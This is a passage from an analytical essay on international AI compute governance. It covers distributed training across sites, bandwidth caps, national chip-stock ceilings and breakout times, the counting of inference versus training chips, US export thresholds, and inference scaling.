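The published evidence on how much compute is lost by splitting training across sites is inconsistent. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same result. Extending the trend, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Google's eight-way runs showed almost no loss. Rahman, who built a simulator from published experiments, finds that drift between the copies usually causes the largest loss, while infrequent exchange loses 2 to 10% and compression about 1%. Drift seems to affect larger models less, which would help anyone attempting a frontier run. But Rahman fitted the main loss factors to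 models of at most 16 billion parameters on at most 16 sites, and nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest simulated runs.

The table applies Epoch AI's trend to the standard case.

| Linked clusters | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Compute needed for equal quality | Time to match a single-cluster run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 days | 1 × 10^26 | 116 days |
| 10 | 12 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 18 days |
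| 100 (the whole stock) | 28 hours | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 days |

Even with the losses, linking ten clusters removes more than four-fifths of the delay that the cluster ceiling was meant to guarantee. The run ceiling still has some effect, because wasted operations count towards it. If the ten clusters stop at 10^26 FLOP, their model is only about as good as one trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on a single cluster. Three months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate would make up the difference.

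Memory also constrains small hidden clusters. Each site in a DiLoCo run normally holds a complete copy of the model, and a group of chips near the 16-chip limit can hold only a moderately large one. Splitting a copy between sites is possible but requires more communication. Rahman nevertheless concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold with clusters below every proposed reporting limit, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. This result comes from a simulator and assumes that the developer has enough data and stays undetected for up to two years. At 10^24 FLOP it requires little extrapolation, because Covenant-72B's training compute was within about a factor of two of that figure.

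Rahman recommends that Scher and colleagues add a memory test to their definition, so that a cluster would also count if it had more memory than 16 H100s. This would make evasion more expensive but would not prevent it. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the size limit if the memory test is not enough, but warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

### Restricting the links between chips

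Engineers could also build the limit into the hardware. In a "fixed set" design, a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance. The owner of a thousand authorised groups could run each one at full speed but could not combine them into a larger cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets among the technical controls in their proposed pause button.

Rahman considers this a direct obstacle to DiLoCo-type training, but that is true only if the chips also restrict slow connections, because DiLoCo was designed to work without fast ones. Existing chips lack the mechanism, and engineers cannot add it to many of them. Millions of unrestricted chips would stay in use for years after the first restricted ones are made.

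A bandwidth cap limits the cables between chips rather than the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text, but the gradients exchanged in training are too large for it. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

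A bandwidth cap would be effective if it were set close to what text output requires. If each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second and a token takes 18 bits, the output is about 2.3 Mbit/s. At that rate, sending one 4-bit update for a model of 400 billion parameters would take eight days. Compression as strong as Covenant's would reduce this to about half a day, which is still far too slow for the exchange intervals that developers have tested. A cap of 5 Gbit/s would have allowed Google's training run across four regions, even though it is far below the hundreds of gigabits per second available inside a data centre.

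A tight bandwidth cap is awkward for real services because images, video and long documents need more bandwidth than short text replies, and operators sometimes have to load a new model. Each exception for these uses leaves room for training traffic. Compression is also still improving, so inspectors would have to review the cap regularly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the remaining exchanges between sites as heavy and easily disrupted by slow sites, and reduces the problem in models of up to a billion parameters.

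Caps also work only where inspectors control the cables. They are reasonable for declared data centres, but covering hidden sites would mean limiting ordinary internet connections, which Rahman rejects as an extreme burden on everyone else. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, but accepts that a competent adversary might evade detection. Rahman expects such monitoring to achieve very little, because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes would not stand out.

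Every large decentralised run so far has used specialised AI chips, and few factories make them, so some sceptics go too far when they conclude that governing compute is futile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that a regulator would need total control of the world's distributed infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many sites act as one. On Epoch AI's trend, spreading a run over a hundred clusters takes 2.5 times as many chip-hours for the same result, so a developer who avoids the cluster ceiling this way needs more chips or more time.

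## The ceiling on chip stocks

The ceiling on a party's chip stock is the broadest of the three. It limits how many chips the party has, so it still constrains a developer who evades the cluster ceiling by linking many sites. The million H100-equivalents in the standard case can perform about 3.2 × 10^28 operations a year, and all of the party's computing must fit within that total, including training runs, failed experiments, synthetic data and answers to customers. Splitting a run into stages or spreading it over a hundred clusters does not raise the total.

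A stock ceiling is also the least specific, because it leaves the party free to decide what the chips do. A party could comply whether it used a million chips to answer patients' medical questions or to train one very large model. Lowering the ceiling does not solve this. A stock ceiling on its own would have to be about 3,200 chips to keep a party from completing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. It would have to be 32 chips to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft, and that would leave a country with almost no AI services.

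### Breakout time

A stock ceiling can still limit how fast a party could break the other rules. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the agreement would need to complete a prohibited run with the chips it already holds:

breakout time = FLOP in the run ÷ (chips held × achieved FLOP/s per chip)

In the table, each chip achieves 10^15 FLOP/s, as in the standard case. A run of 10^28 FLOP would be about twenty times the size of the largest run so far.

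| Chips held (H100-equivalents) | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 32 years |

These times assume that the party can put all its chips on one job without losing efficiency. If it had to link a hundred separate clusters, the efficiency losses that Epoch AI projects would increase the time from 28 hours to 2.8 days. The party would also have to write and test code, collect data and disconnect customers, but it could do most of this preparation before openly breaking the agreement.

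A tenfold cut in the chip stock makes breakout take ten times as long, but this adds little delay for small runs. Under MIRI's ceiling, a party that had given up 99% of its chips could still finish a prohibited run in little more than a day. For a run of 10^28 FLOP, the same 99% cut would extend the time needed from four months to three decades if training methods didn't improve. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months.

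If an agreement caps training runs but leaves existing chips in place, other governments would therefore have about a day to respond to an open violation of a 10^26 ceiling, and minutes if the ceiling is 10^24. Sanctions take far longer, so inspectors would have to prevent the run from starting, or someone would have to be able to switch the chips off at once.

### MIRI's case for keeping the chips

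MIRI's draft is an agreement of this kind. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying the chips because they expect monitoring to work, but they concede that they may not have found the best balance between political viability and effectiveness.

They also define breakout differently, as the time from a group's first attempt to build superintelligence until it succeeds. Success would probably take many training runs and experiments, so even a party with a million chips might need months or longer. That might give sanctions time to work, but outsiders may not know how close the violator already is to success.

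The draft has several provisions that compensate for a short breakout time. It concentrates chips at declared sites, where other governments can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. (The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "destroy" instead of "disable".) It also allows mechanisms for the Executive Council to turn chips off remotely, though Scher and colleagues expect ideal versions of such hardware controls to take two to five years to develop. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter than those for chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after that country withdrew. Any transfer of such equipment needs the consent of both the United States and China.

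The draft requires owners to power off chips whose use inspectors cannot establish. This can end a violation, but it hardly lengthens breakout time, since an owner who expels the inspectors can turn the chips back on. Only destroying chips rules out their use in a breakout. Scher and colleagues do not consider destroying just some of the chips. With a ceiling on training runs as low as 10^24 FLOP, that omission matters little, because any stock large enough to provide useful services could finish a prohibited run within days. Partial destruction deserves more attention in agreements whose drafters think the danger begins at 10^28 FLOP.

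### Whose chips are they?

A national ceiling on AI chips needs a rule for assigning each chip to a country. Unlike a missile silo, which belongs to the country it stands in, a chip can have an owner in one country, be located in a second and be used by a company in a third.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, count as owning very few chips. This rule doesn't affect a national total when the owner and the renter are both American, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on China and technology, counts each source of computing power separately, and adding the sources one at a time gives three different totals.

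| Counting rule | China's stock (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made | 1.4 million |
| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 million |
| All chips that Chinese companies use, including those they rent abroad | 2.8 million |

The broadest rule gives twice the total of the narrowest. The estimates are also rough. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the last figure is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and none of the four major American cloud providers would tell it how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk puts smuggling at about 450,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

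Renting makes it easy to shift compute between countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, so nearly half the world's stock could change users without any chips being moved. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, gives a forecast that Chinese companies will increase their remote use of compute from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

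American export rules have faced the same problem. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced caps, since rescinded, on the AI chips that most countries could import. These were the closest thing yet to national stock ceilings. But Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that a capped country could get around its limit by hosting data centres of American cloud companies that the US government had vetted. Those companies had a separate limit, which required them to keep at least 75% of their advanced compute in a favoured group of countries. A company with 2 million chips could thus place 500,000 in capped countries, or a million if it doubled its holdings.

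Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, whether chips need a licence depends on who uses their compute. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Whether a ceiling should count chips by location or by user depends on its purpose. Location matters most for breakout, because a host government can cut off a foreign tenant or seize the chips. The user matters more for experiments and synthetic data, which a company can accumulate over years of lawful renting. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel long distances. A commenter objects that this delay is no real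 barrier. That seems right, because the chips in a Malaysian data centre need fast links to one another but only a modest link to a developer in Beijing.

An agreement could count a rented chip twice, once toward the host country's ceiling and once toward the tenant's. Double counting would overstate the world total and discourage lawful trade, but it would prevent both countries from using rentals to escape their ceilings. Countries outside the agreement are another problem. Scher and colleagues would let them rent monitored chips from the parties, but mention a ban on such renting as a stricter option.

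### Storage, repair and replacement

A party could also stay under its ceiling by declaring some of its chips broken or keeping them in a warehouse. New START limited both deployed and non-deployed launchers, and MIRI's draft similarly counts broken, surplus and retired chips in its register as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners may not salvage or resell the parts without permission.

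Today's estimates could not serve as a treaty register. Epoch AI generally counts chips when the seller reports the revenue, which can be months before the chips are running in a data centre, and it leaves out unsold inventory. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out. A register would have to follow each chip from the factory, as MIRI's production monitoring would. It would also need an allowance for small holdings, which MIRI's register leaves out. If 10,000 owners each had 15 H100s, together they would hold 150,000, or 15% of the ceiling in the standard case.

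If the ceiling counts chips without regard to speed, a party can add computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. A party that replaced a million H100s with a million B200s would keep the same number of chips, but its breakout time for a run of 10^26 FLOP would fall from 28 hours to 11. Under a ceiling in H100-equivalents, it would have to destroy five H100s for every two B200s it installed. If the party may install the new chips before destroying the old ones, it can exceed the ceiling for as long as it finds reasons to delay, but if it must destroy the old ones first, it loses capacity until the new chips are running.

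### Limiting production instead

A production cap limits how many chips enter the stock each year, a flow, and leaves the existing stock alone:

next year's stock = this year's stock + new chips − chips destroyed or worn out

Suppose the party in the standard case is allowed to acquire 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, and its existing chips are evenly spread in age. If it retires chips after five years, its stock falls from a million to 500,000 in that time. If it keeps them for ten, its stock stays at a million. Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, so a cap that makes new chips scarce gives owners a reason to keep old ones longer.

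Holding chip production at its current rate would not freeze the stock either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at year-end. If the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million were new. If production continued at that rate and chips lasted five years, the stock would grow to about 67 million. To hold it at 20 million, factories would have to cut output by 70%, to 4 million a year.

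A production cap is easier to monitor because inspectors need to watch only a few factories and do not have to find chips that companies sold years ago. But it affects breakout slowly, and a factory running at a tenth of its capacity under the cap could raise its output soon after a party withdrew. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could ban new AI chips altogether if monitoring production or preventing smuggling proved impossible.

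In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader proposes relying mainly on limits to compute supply. Algorithmic research would continue, but heavy restrictions on chips would slow it. The reader thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years, but gives no calculation. Another reader objects that researchers may discover an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. This objection is as serious for a ceiling on chip stocks as for one on training runs.

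### Equal, proportional and pooled ceilings

To set a ceiling on national stocks, the parties must also agree on each country's share. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that in 2027 the compute installed in the United States will be six to seven times what is available to Chinese firms, or twelve times if Washington tightens its controls and enforces them. Suppose the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents and China has 2.5 million. The table shows how long each country would need for a 10^28 FLOP training run under different rules.

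| Rule | US ceiling | Chinese ceiling | US breakout | Chinese breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: both freeze | 15 million | 2.5 million | 8 days | 46 days |
| Proportional: both halve | 7.5 million | 1.25 million | 15 days | 93 days |
| Equal, at China's level | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 46 days | 46 days |
| Equal, at the US level | 15 million | 15 million | 8 days | 8 days, once China has the chips |
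| Shared pool, with 250,000 each outside it | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Proportional ceilings favour the United States, which keeps its sixfold lead however deep the cuts. China would have more reason to look for substitutes, as Japan did after the Washington Naval Treaty gave it 60% of the American tonnage. Equal ceilings favour China, and according to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's forecasters think an enforced tie would appeal to Beijing because it is behind. An equal ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up five-sixths of its chips. If the ceiling were set at the American level, the United States would give up nothing at first, but China could use its allowance only if it could obtain the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even on very aggressive assumptions, Huawei, China's leading AI chip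 maker, would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The two kinds of ceiling also create different incentives before the agreement starts. If shares depend on present holdings, each party has a reason to buy chips before the counting date and to declare everything it has, even smuggled chips. Under equal ceilings, a party does better to hide chips. The parties would also argue about which unit to measure holdings in. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11% in gigawatts of power, whereas the legal purchases and domestic production in ChinaTalk's estimate come to about 7% of the world's H100-equivalents. A baseline in gigawatts would give China a larger share, because its chips do less computing per watt.

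Whether China would accept a fixed ratio of chip stocks depends as much on the American lead it expects as on present holdings. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, that lead ranges from threefold to seventeenfold in 2030, depending on US policy and how quickly China expands production. A permanent ratio of six to one would be a loss for China if it expected the gap to narrow to threefold, but a gain if it expected a seventeenfold gap.

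In a shared pool, the parties would keep a small, equal number of chips at home and place the rest at jointly controlled sites, dividing the computing time by agreement. The United States could receive most of the computing time and still have the same breakout time as China. MIRI's draft already lets owners keep using their chips remotely after inspectors have moved the chips to a declared site. The pool would be hard to site, because a government with the chips on its soil could seize them as soon as the agreement collapsed. A pool that neither country could quickly seize would make both more secure, but the United States would give up physical control of far more chips than China would.

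Equal ceilings and proportional ceilings both work poorly for everyone else. If each of the world's roughly 190 countries could hold 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the ceilings would add up to 475 million, more than twenty times the existing stock. Ceilings proportional to present holdings would leave most countries with almost no chips.

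## Counting inference chips and training chips differently

A ceiling in H100-equivalents counts every chip by its arithmetic speed, regardless of its intended use. Some newer chips are designed mainly for inference, which means running finished models. A government that wants plenty of AI services but no frontier training might ask to hold more of these chips. Negotiators could allow this by counting inference chips at less than full weight, as START did with bombers. Whether that is safe depends on how poorly inference chips perform when used for training.

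### Why the two jobs favour different hardware

A language model answers a question in two stages. It processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, usually limits the speed of this second stage.

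Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 21 milliseconds and a single conversation gets at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.07 milliseconds. Operators use the idle time by serving many conversations with each pass. For 8-bit parameters, the number needed to keep the arithmetic units fully busy is roughly:

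conversations = peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth in bytes per second)

For an H100, that is about 300. Each conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for all the text so far. A good inference chip therefore has a lot of fast memory but needs less arithmetic capacity.

In training, each pass through the parameters serves millions of tokens, so arithmetic speed matters more than it does in inference. Training also takes more memory per parameter, commonly about 16 bytes compared with one for inference, because the chips must also hold gradients and running averages. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs about 6.4 terabytes, the memory of 80 H100s, and all those chips have to exchange data constantly over fast links. Inference often works well in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, while training keeps some values in 16 or 32 bits so that small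 updates are not lost to rounding. Training also needs software for the backward pass and for combining gradients across thousands of chips, which a company that sells only inference chips may never write.

A training chip has everything that inference requires, though not in the cheapest proportions. Only some inference chips can also train. The backward pass, like the forward pass, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so an inference chip can do it if it has enough memory and good links. Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes of memory, so holding the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 300 of them, and training it would take nearly 5,000.

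### Google's two chips

In April 2026, Google split its TPU line into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their specifications.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pretraining | Serving and reasoning |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
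| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Largest directly linked group | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |

The training chip, the 8t, has about three-quarters of the memory and bandwidth of the inference chip, the 8i, so it should generate text at roughly three-quarters of the rate. The two chips have similar link speeds. Google Cloud puts the 8i's links at 19.2 terabits per second, double the previous generation's, and the 8t's links doubled as well. But Google arranges the links differently. In a group of 1,024 chips, data crosses at most seven links on the 8i, compared with 16 in the grid that the 8t uses. The shorter paths reduce delays when a model is answering. The 8t's grid suits the steadier traffic of pretraining, and another network can connect more than 134,000 of the training chips.

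An equal-weight count might rate the inference chip, the 8i, above the training chip, the 8t. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives a group of 1,152 8i chips a peak of 11.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 10.1 × 10^15 per chip, which is the same as Google's 4-bit figure. The 8t's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, or about 6.3 × 10^15. Under the rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, the 8i would count as 5.1 H100-equivalents and the 8t as 3.2. If the 8i's speed also halves at 8 bits, it would count as 2.6. Inspectors would have to measure the 8i to find out which figure is right.

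At the higher figure and an optimistic 50% utilisation, one group of 8i chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in two days and 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days.

Product labels don't help distinguish inference chips from training chips. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both chips support every stage of AI development and run the same code. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises the 8i as "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning", and recommends the 8tx, a later system for confidential inference, for small-scale training too. Nvidia does not divide its main line this way, and its general-purpose Rubin chip has more memory bandwidth than the 8i, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

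### Four counting rules applied to one fleet

Suppose the party in the standard case owns a million chips, each with the arithmetic speed of one H100. It bought 400,000 as training chips and 600,000 as inference chips. Suppose also that an inference chip does 60% as much work in a large training run as a training chip. This percentage is invented, and nobody has published a reliable general figure. If the party used all its chips for training, it would have the capacity of 760,000 training chips.

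An agreement could count this fleet in four ways:

- One pool: every chip has equal weight, under a ceiling of 1,000,000.
- Separate ceilings: at most 400,000 training chips and 600,000 inference chips.
- Discount: one ceiling of 1,000,000, with each inference chip counting as a quarter.
- Exemption: one ceiling of 1,000,000, with no weight for chips whose hardware prevents training. All 600,000 inference chips have such a lock.

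The table shows what happens if the party keeps its current chips and then fills any room left under the ceiling. Training capacity is measured in training chips.

| Rule | The fleet counts as | The party may add | Training capacity if inference chips cannot train | Training capacity if they train at 60% | Breakout time for 10^26 FLOP at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1,000,000 | Nothing | 400,000 | 760,000 | 37 hours |
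| Separate ceilings | 400,000 and 600,000 | Nothing | 400,000 | 760,000 | 37 hours |
| Discount | 550,000 | 1,800,000 inference chips | 400,000 | 1,840,000 | 15 hours |
| Exemption | 400,000 | 600,000 training chips and any number of locked chips | 1,000,000 | At least 1,360,000 | At most 21 hours |

A single pool is the simplest rule because nobody has to decide what a chip is for, but it lets the party replace its inference chips with training chips one for one, until it has 1,000,000 training chips. Separate ceilings forbid that exchange but give the party a reason to pass off training chips as inference chips. Even if every chip in the inference category were secretly a full training chip, the party would still have no more than the 1,000,000 training chips that a single pool would allow.

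A discount has no such safeguard. If the party fills its whole allowance with inference chips, its training capacity is:

training capacity = ceiling × (an inference chip's real value in training ÷ its weight in the count)

With a real value of 0.6 and a weight of 0.25, the party could own 4,000,000 inference chips and train as if it had 2,400,000 training chips, 2.4 times the nominal ceiling. A weight of 0.6 would remove the advantage for this chip, but better software or the next chip model could bring it back. Correcting the weight later would be hard, because 4,000,000 chips bought at a weight of 0.25 would then count as 2,400,000 training chips, and the party would have to destroy about 2.3 million of its inference chips to meet the ceiling. Negotiators could avoid this by starting with a high weight and lowering it only after tests.

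Even if the locks work, the exemption in the example makes room for another 600,000 training chips. Drafters who exempt locked chips should also lower the ceiling for unlocked chips, in this case to 400,000.

### Can a chip be locked against training?

The surest way to keep an inference chip from being used for training is to build one model into it. The startup Taalas has made a chip with the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, wired into its circuits. Its owner can't use it to train a new model, but can't load a different one either, so every major update requires new hardware. Few operators of large services would accept that for all their chips.

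Programmable chips are harder to lock to inference, because training and inference both use matrix multiplication and blocking it would stop both. The lock has to restrict something else, such as the links between chips or the programs a chip will accept. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, placed next to the AI chip, that controls which other chips the AI chip may contact. It also saves snapshots of the AI chip's memory, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. An enclosure would destroy the chip in response to tampering. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development must start early.

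Nvidia has tried a milder lock of this kind. In February 2021 it launched a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ether. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally disabled the lock in a test driver it published, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that defeated it completely. Nvidia's lock depended on software and had no tamper-proof enclosure, so a treaty lock could be much stronger. But it would have to withstand governments, which have far more resources than miners. Under an exemption, one successful attack could turn every locked chip of the same design into an uncounted training chip.

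### How US export thresholds shaped chips

American export controls are the best evidence of how chipmakers respond when a rule is based on only some of a chip's features. The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a Commerce Department rule that restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It applied only to chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links. The threshold for links was 600 gigabytes per second, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

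Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. The table uses Nvidia's specifications. Total processing performance (TPP), explained below, is the American measure of arithmetic speed.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,840 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
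| H800 | 15,840 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, whose links are less than half as fast as the H100's. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, according to DeepSeek's technical report. To work around the slow links, its engineers limited how many machines each token could be sent to and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. The run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak and a sixth of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, so the slow links may have reduced efficiency a good deal, but nobody can say how much without a matching run on H100s. Even with these links, DeepSeek completed a run three times the size of MIRI's ceiling.

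The agency dropped the link threshold in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. Export Compliance Daily quotes its reason, that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The new rule measures arithmetic alone, using this formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

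An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. Scher and colleagues use this score for one H100-equivalent. The rule also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this second measure, a maker could divide a fast chip into several small ones that each fell below the TPP threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the thresholds. The stricter category covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

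Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both thresholds for the second category. It had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, and its links were as fast as the H100's. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an H20 would generate text faster than an H100 if each chip served fewer than about 44 conversations at once. The rule had therefore allowed the sale of a very good inference chip while blocking a training chip. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence because of its memory and link bandwidth, but the government reversed its position that summer.

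The policy then loosened further. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, as Pillsbury reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s now get case-by-case review, while faster ones still face a presumption of denial. Google's 8t and 8i would exceed both limits. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China at half the quantity shipped to US customers. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group still treated an end to the H200 licences as only a possibility.

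The remote-access rule of November 2026 goes back to measuring compute by arithmetic alone. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre provides "significant" compute to a Chinese company once the total TPP exceeds 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H100s, and sites that share work as a unified whole count together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to keep this much computing power from being used to train or run advanced models. In effect, the rule counts training and inference chips in one pool. It exempts a use rather than a type of chip, so online shops and social networks may run their recommendation systems without a licence.

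A stock ceiling would not reproduce all of these effects. Export thresholds give makers a reason to design chips that fall just below them, since a chip with a TPP of 2,399 may escape while one with 2,400 does not. A ceiling on total H100-equivalents would count the H20 as 0.15 and a slightly faster chip as slightly more, so there would be no threshold for a chip to stay under. But the ceiling would still undercount chips that are strong in ways it does not measure, which would give makers a reason to produce more of them.

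### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

The most serious objection to discounting inference chips is that the line between training and inference is disappearing in AI development. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning can be inference, as it was for INTELLECT-2, and generating synthetic data is inference too. A chip that would be poor at pretraining may be excellent for this work.

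A developer might have 100 H100s, with 80 generating attempts at practice tasks and 20 updating the model's parameters. If memory bandwidth limits the generating, 67 H20s can replace the 80 H100s, because each H20 reads its memory 1.19 times as fast. In a count based on arithmetic speed, those 67 chips equal only 10 H100s, so the developer's total falls from 100 H100-equivalents to 30, even though training goes just as fast. The reduction would be smaller if the developer could batch hundreds of attempts on each chip, because the H20's lower arithmetic speed would then limit the generating. Long attempts make such large batches difficult because they fill up memory.

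Supporters of a discount can reply that reinforcement learning needs a capable starting model, which a party without enough training chips would struggle to pretrain. This argument is fair where no such model exists, but weak for the United States and China, whose companies already have strong models. It is weaker still where anyone can download a capable model.

A better reply is to change the measure. If a chip counts by its arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth relative to an H100, whichever ratio is higher, an H20 counts as 1.19 H100s. The 67 H20s then count as 80, which brings the developer's holding back to 100. The drawback is that hospitals and schools would use up their country's allowance faster when they bought efficient inference chips, but negotiators can compensate for that openly by raising the inference ceiling.

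Separate ceilings make the consequences easy to calculate in advance. If a party had 400,000 training chips and 2,000,000 inference chips that trained at 60% of a training chip's speed, it could have the training capacity of 1,600,000 training chips. At worst, if every inference chip turned out to be a full training chip, it would have the capacity of 2,400,000. Counting inference chips at a discount instead might allow the same services at first, but the worst case would grow as inference chips got better at training.

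## Inference compute as a substitute for training compute

A developer barred from training a larger model can often get better results from an existing one by using more computation on each task. Researchers call this inference scaling, and the computation it uses does not count towards a ceiling on training runs. How far it undermines such a ceiling depends on how much inference is needed to replace a given amount of training, and on how many tasks the developer wants better results for.

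### Four ways to spend more on a task

The simplest method is to have the model reason for longer. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it break a problem down and correct mistakes along the way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that an ordinary model would have needed ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on some science and mathematics tests.

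A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then for k independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 500 give 99%. If the chance is one in 100,000, 100 attempts give only 0.1%. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, each additional one often takes exponentially more compute.

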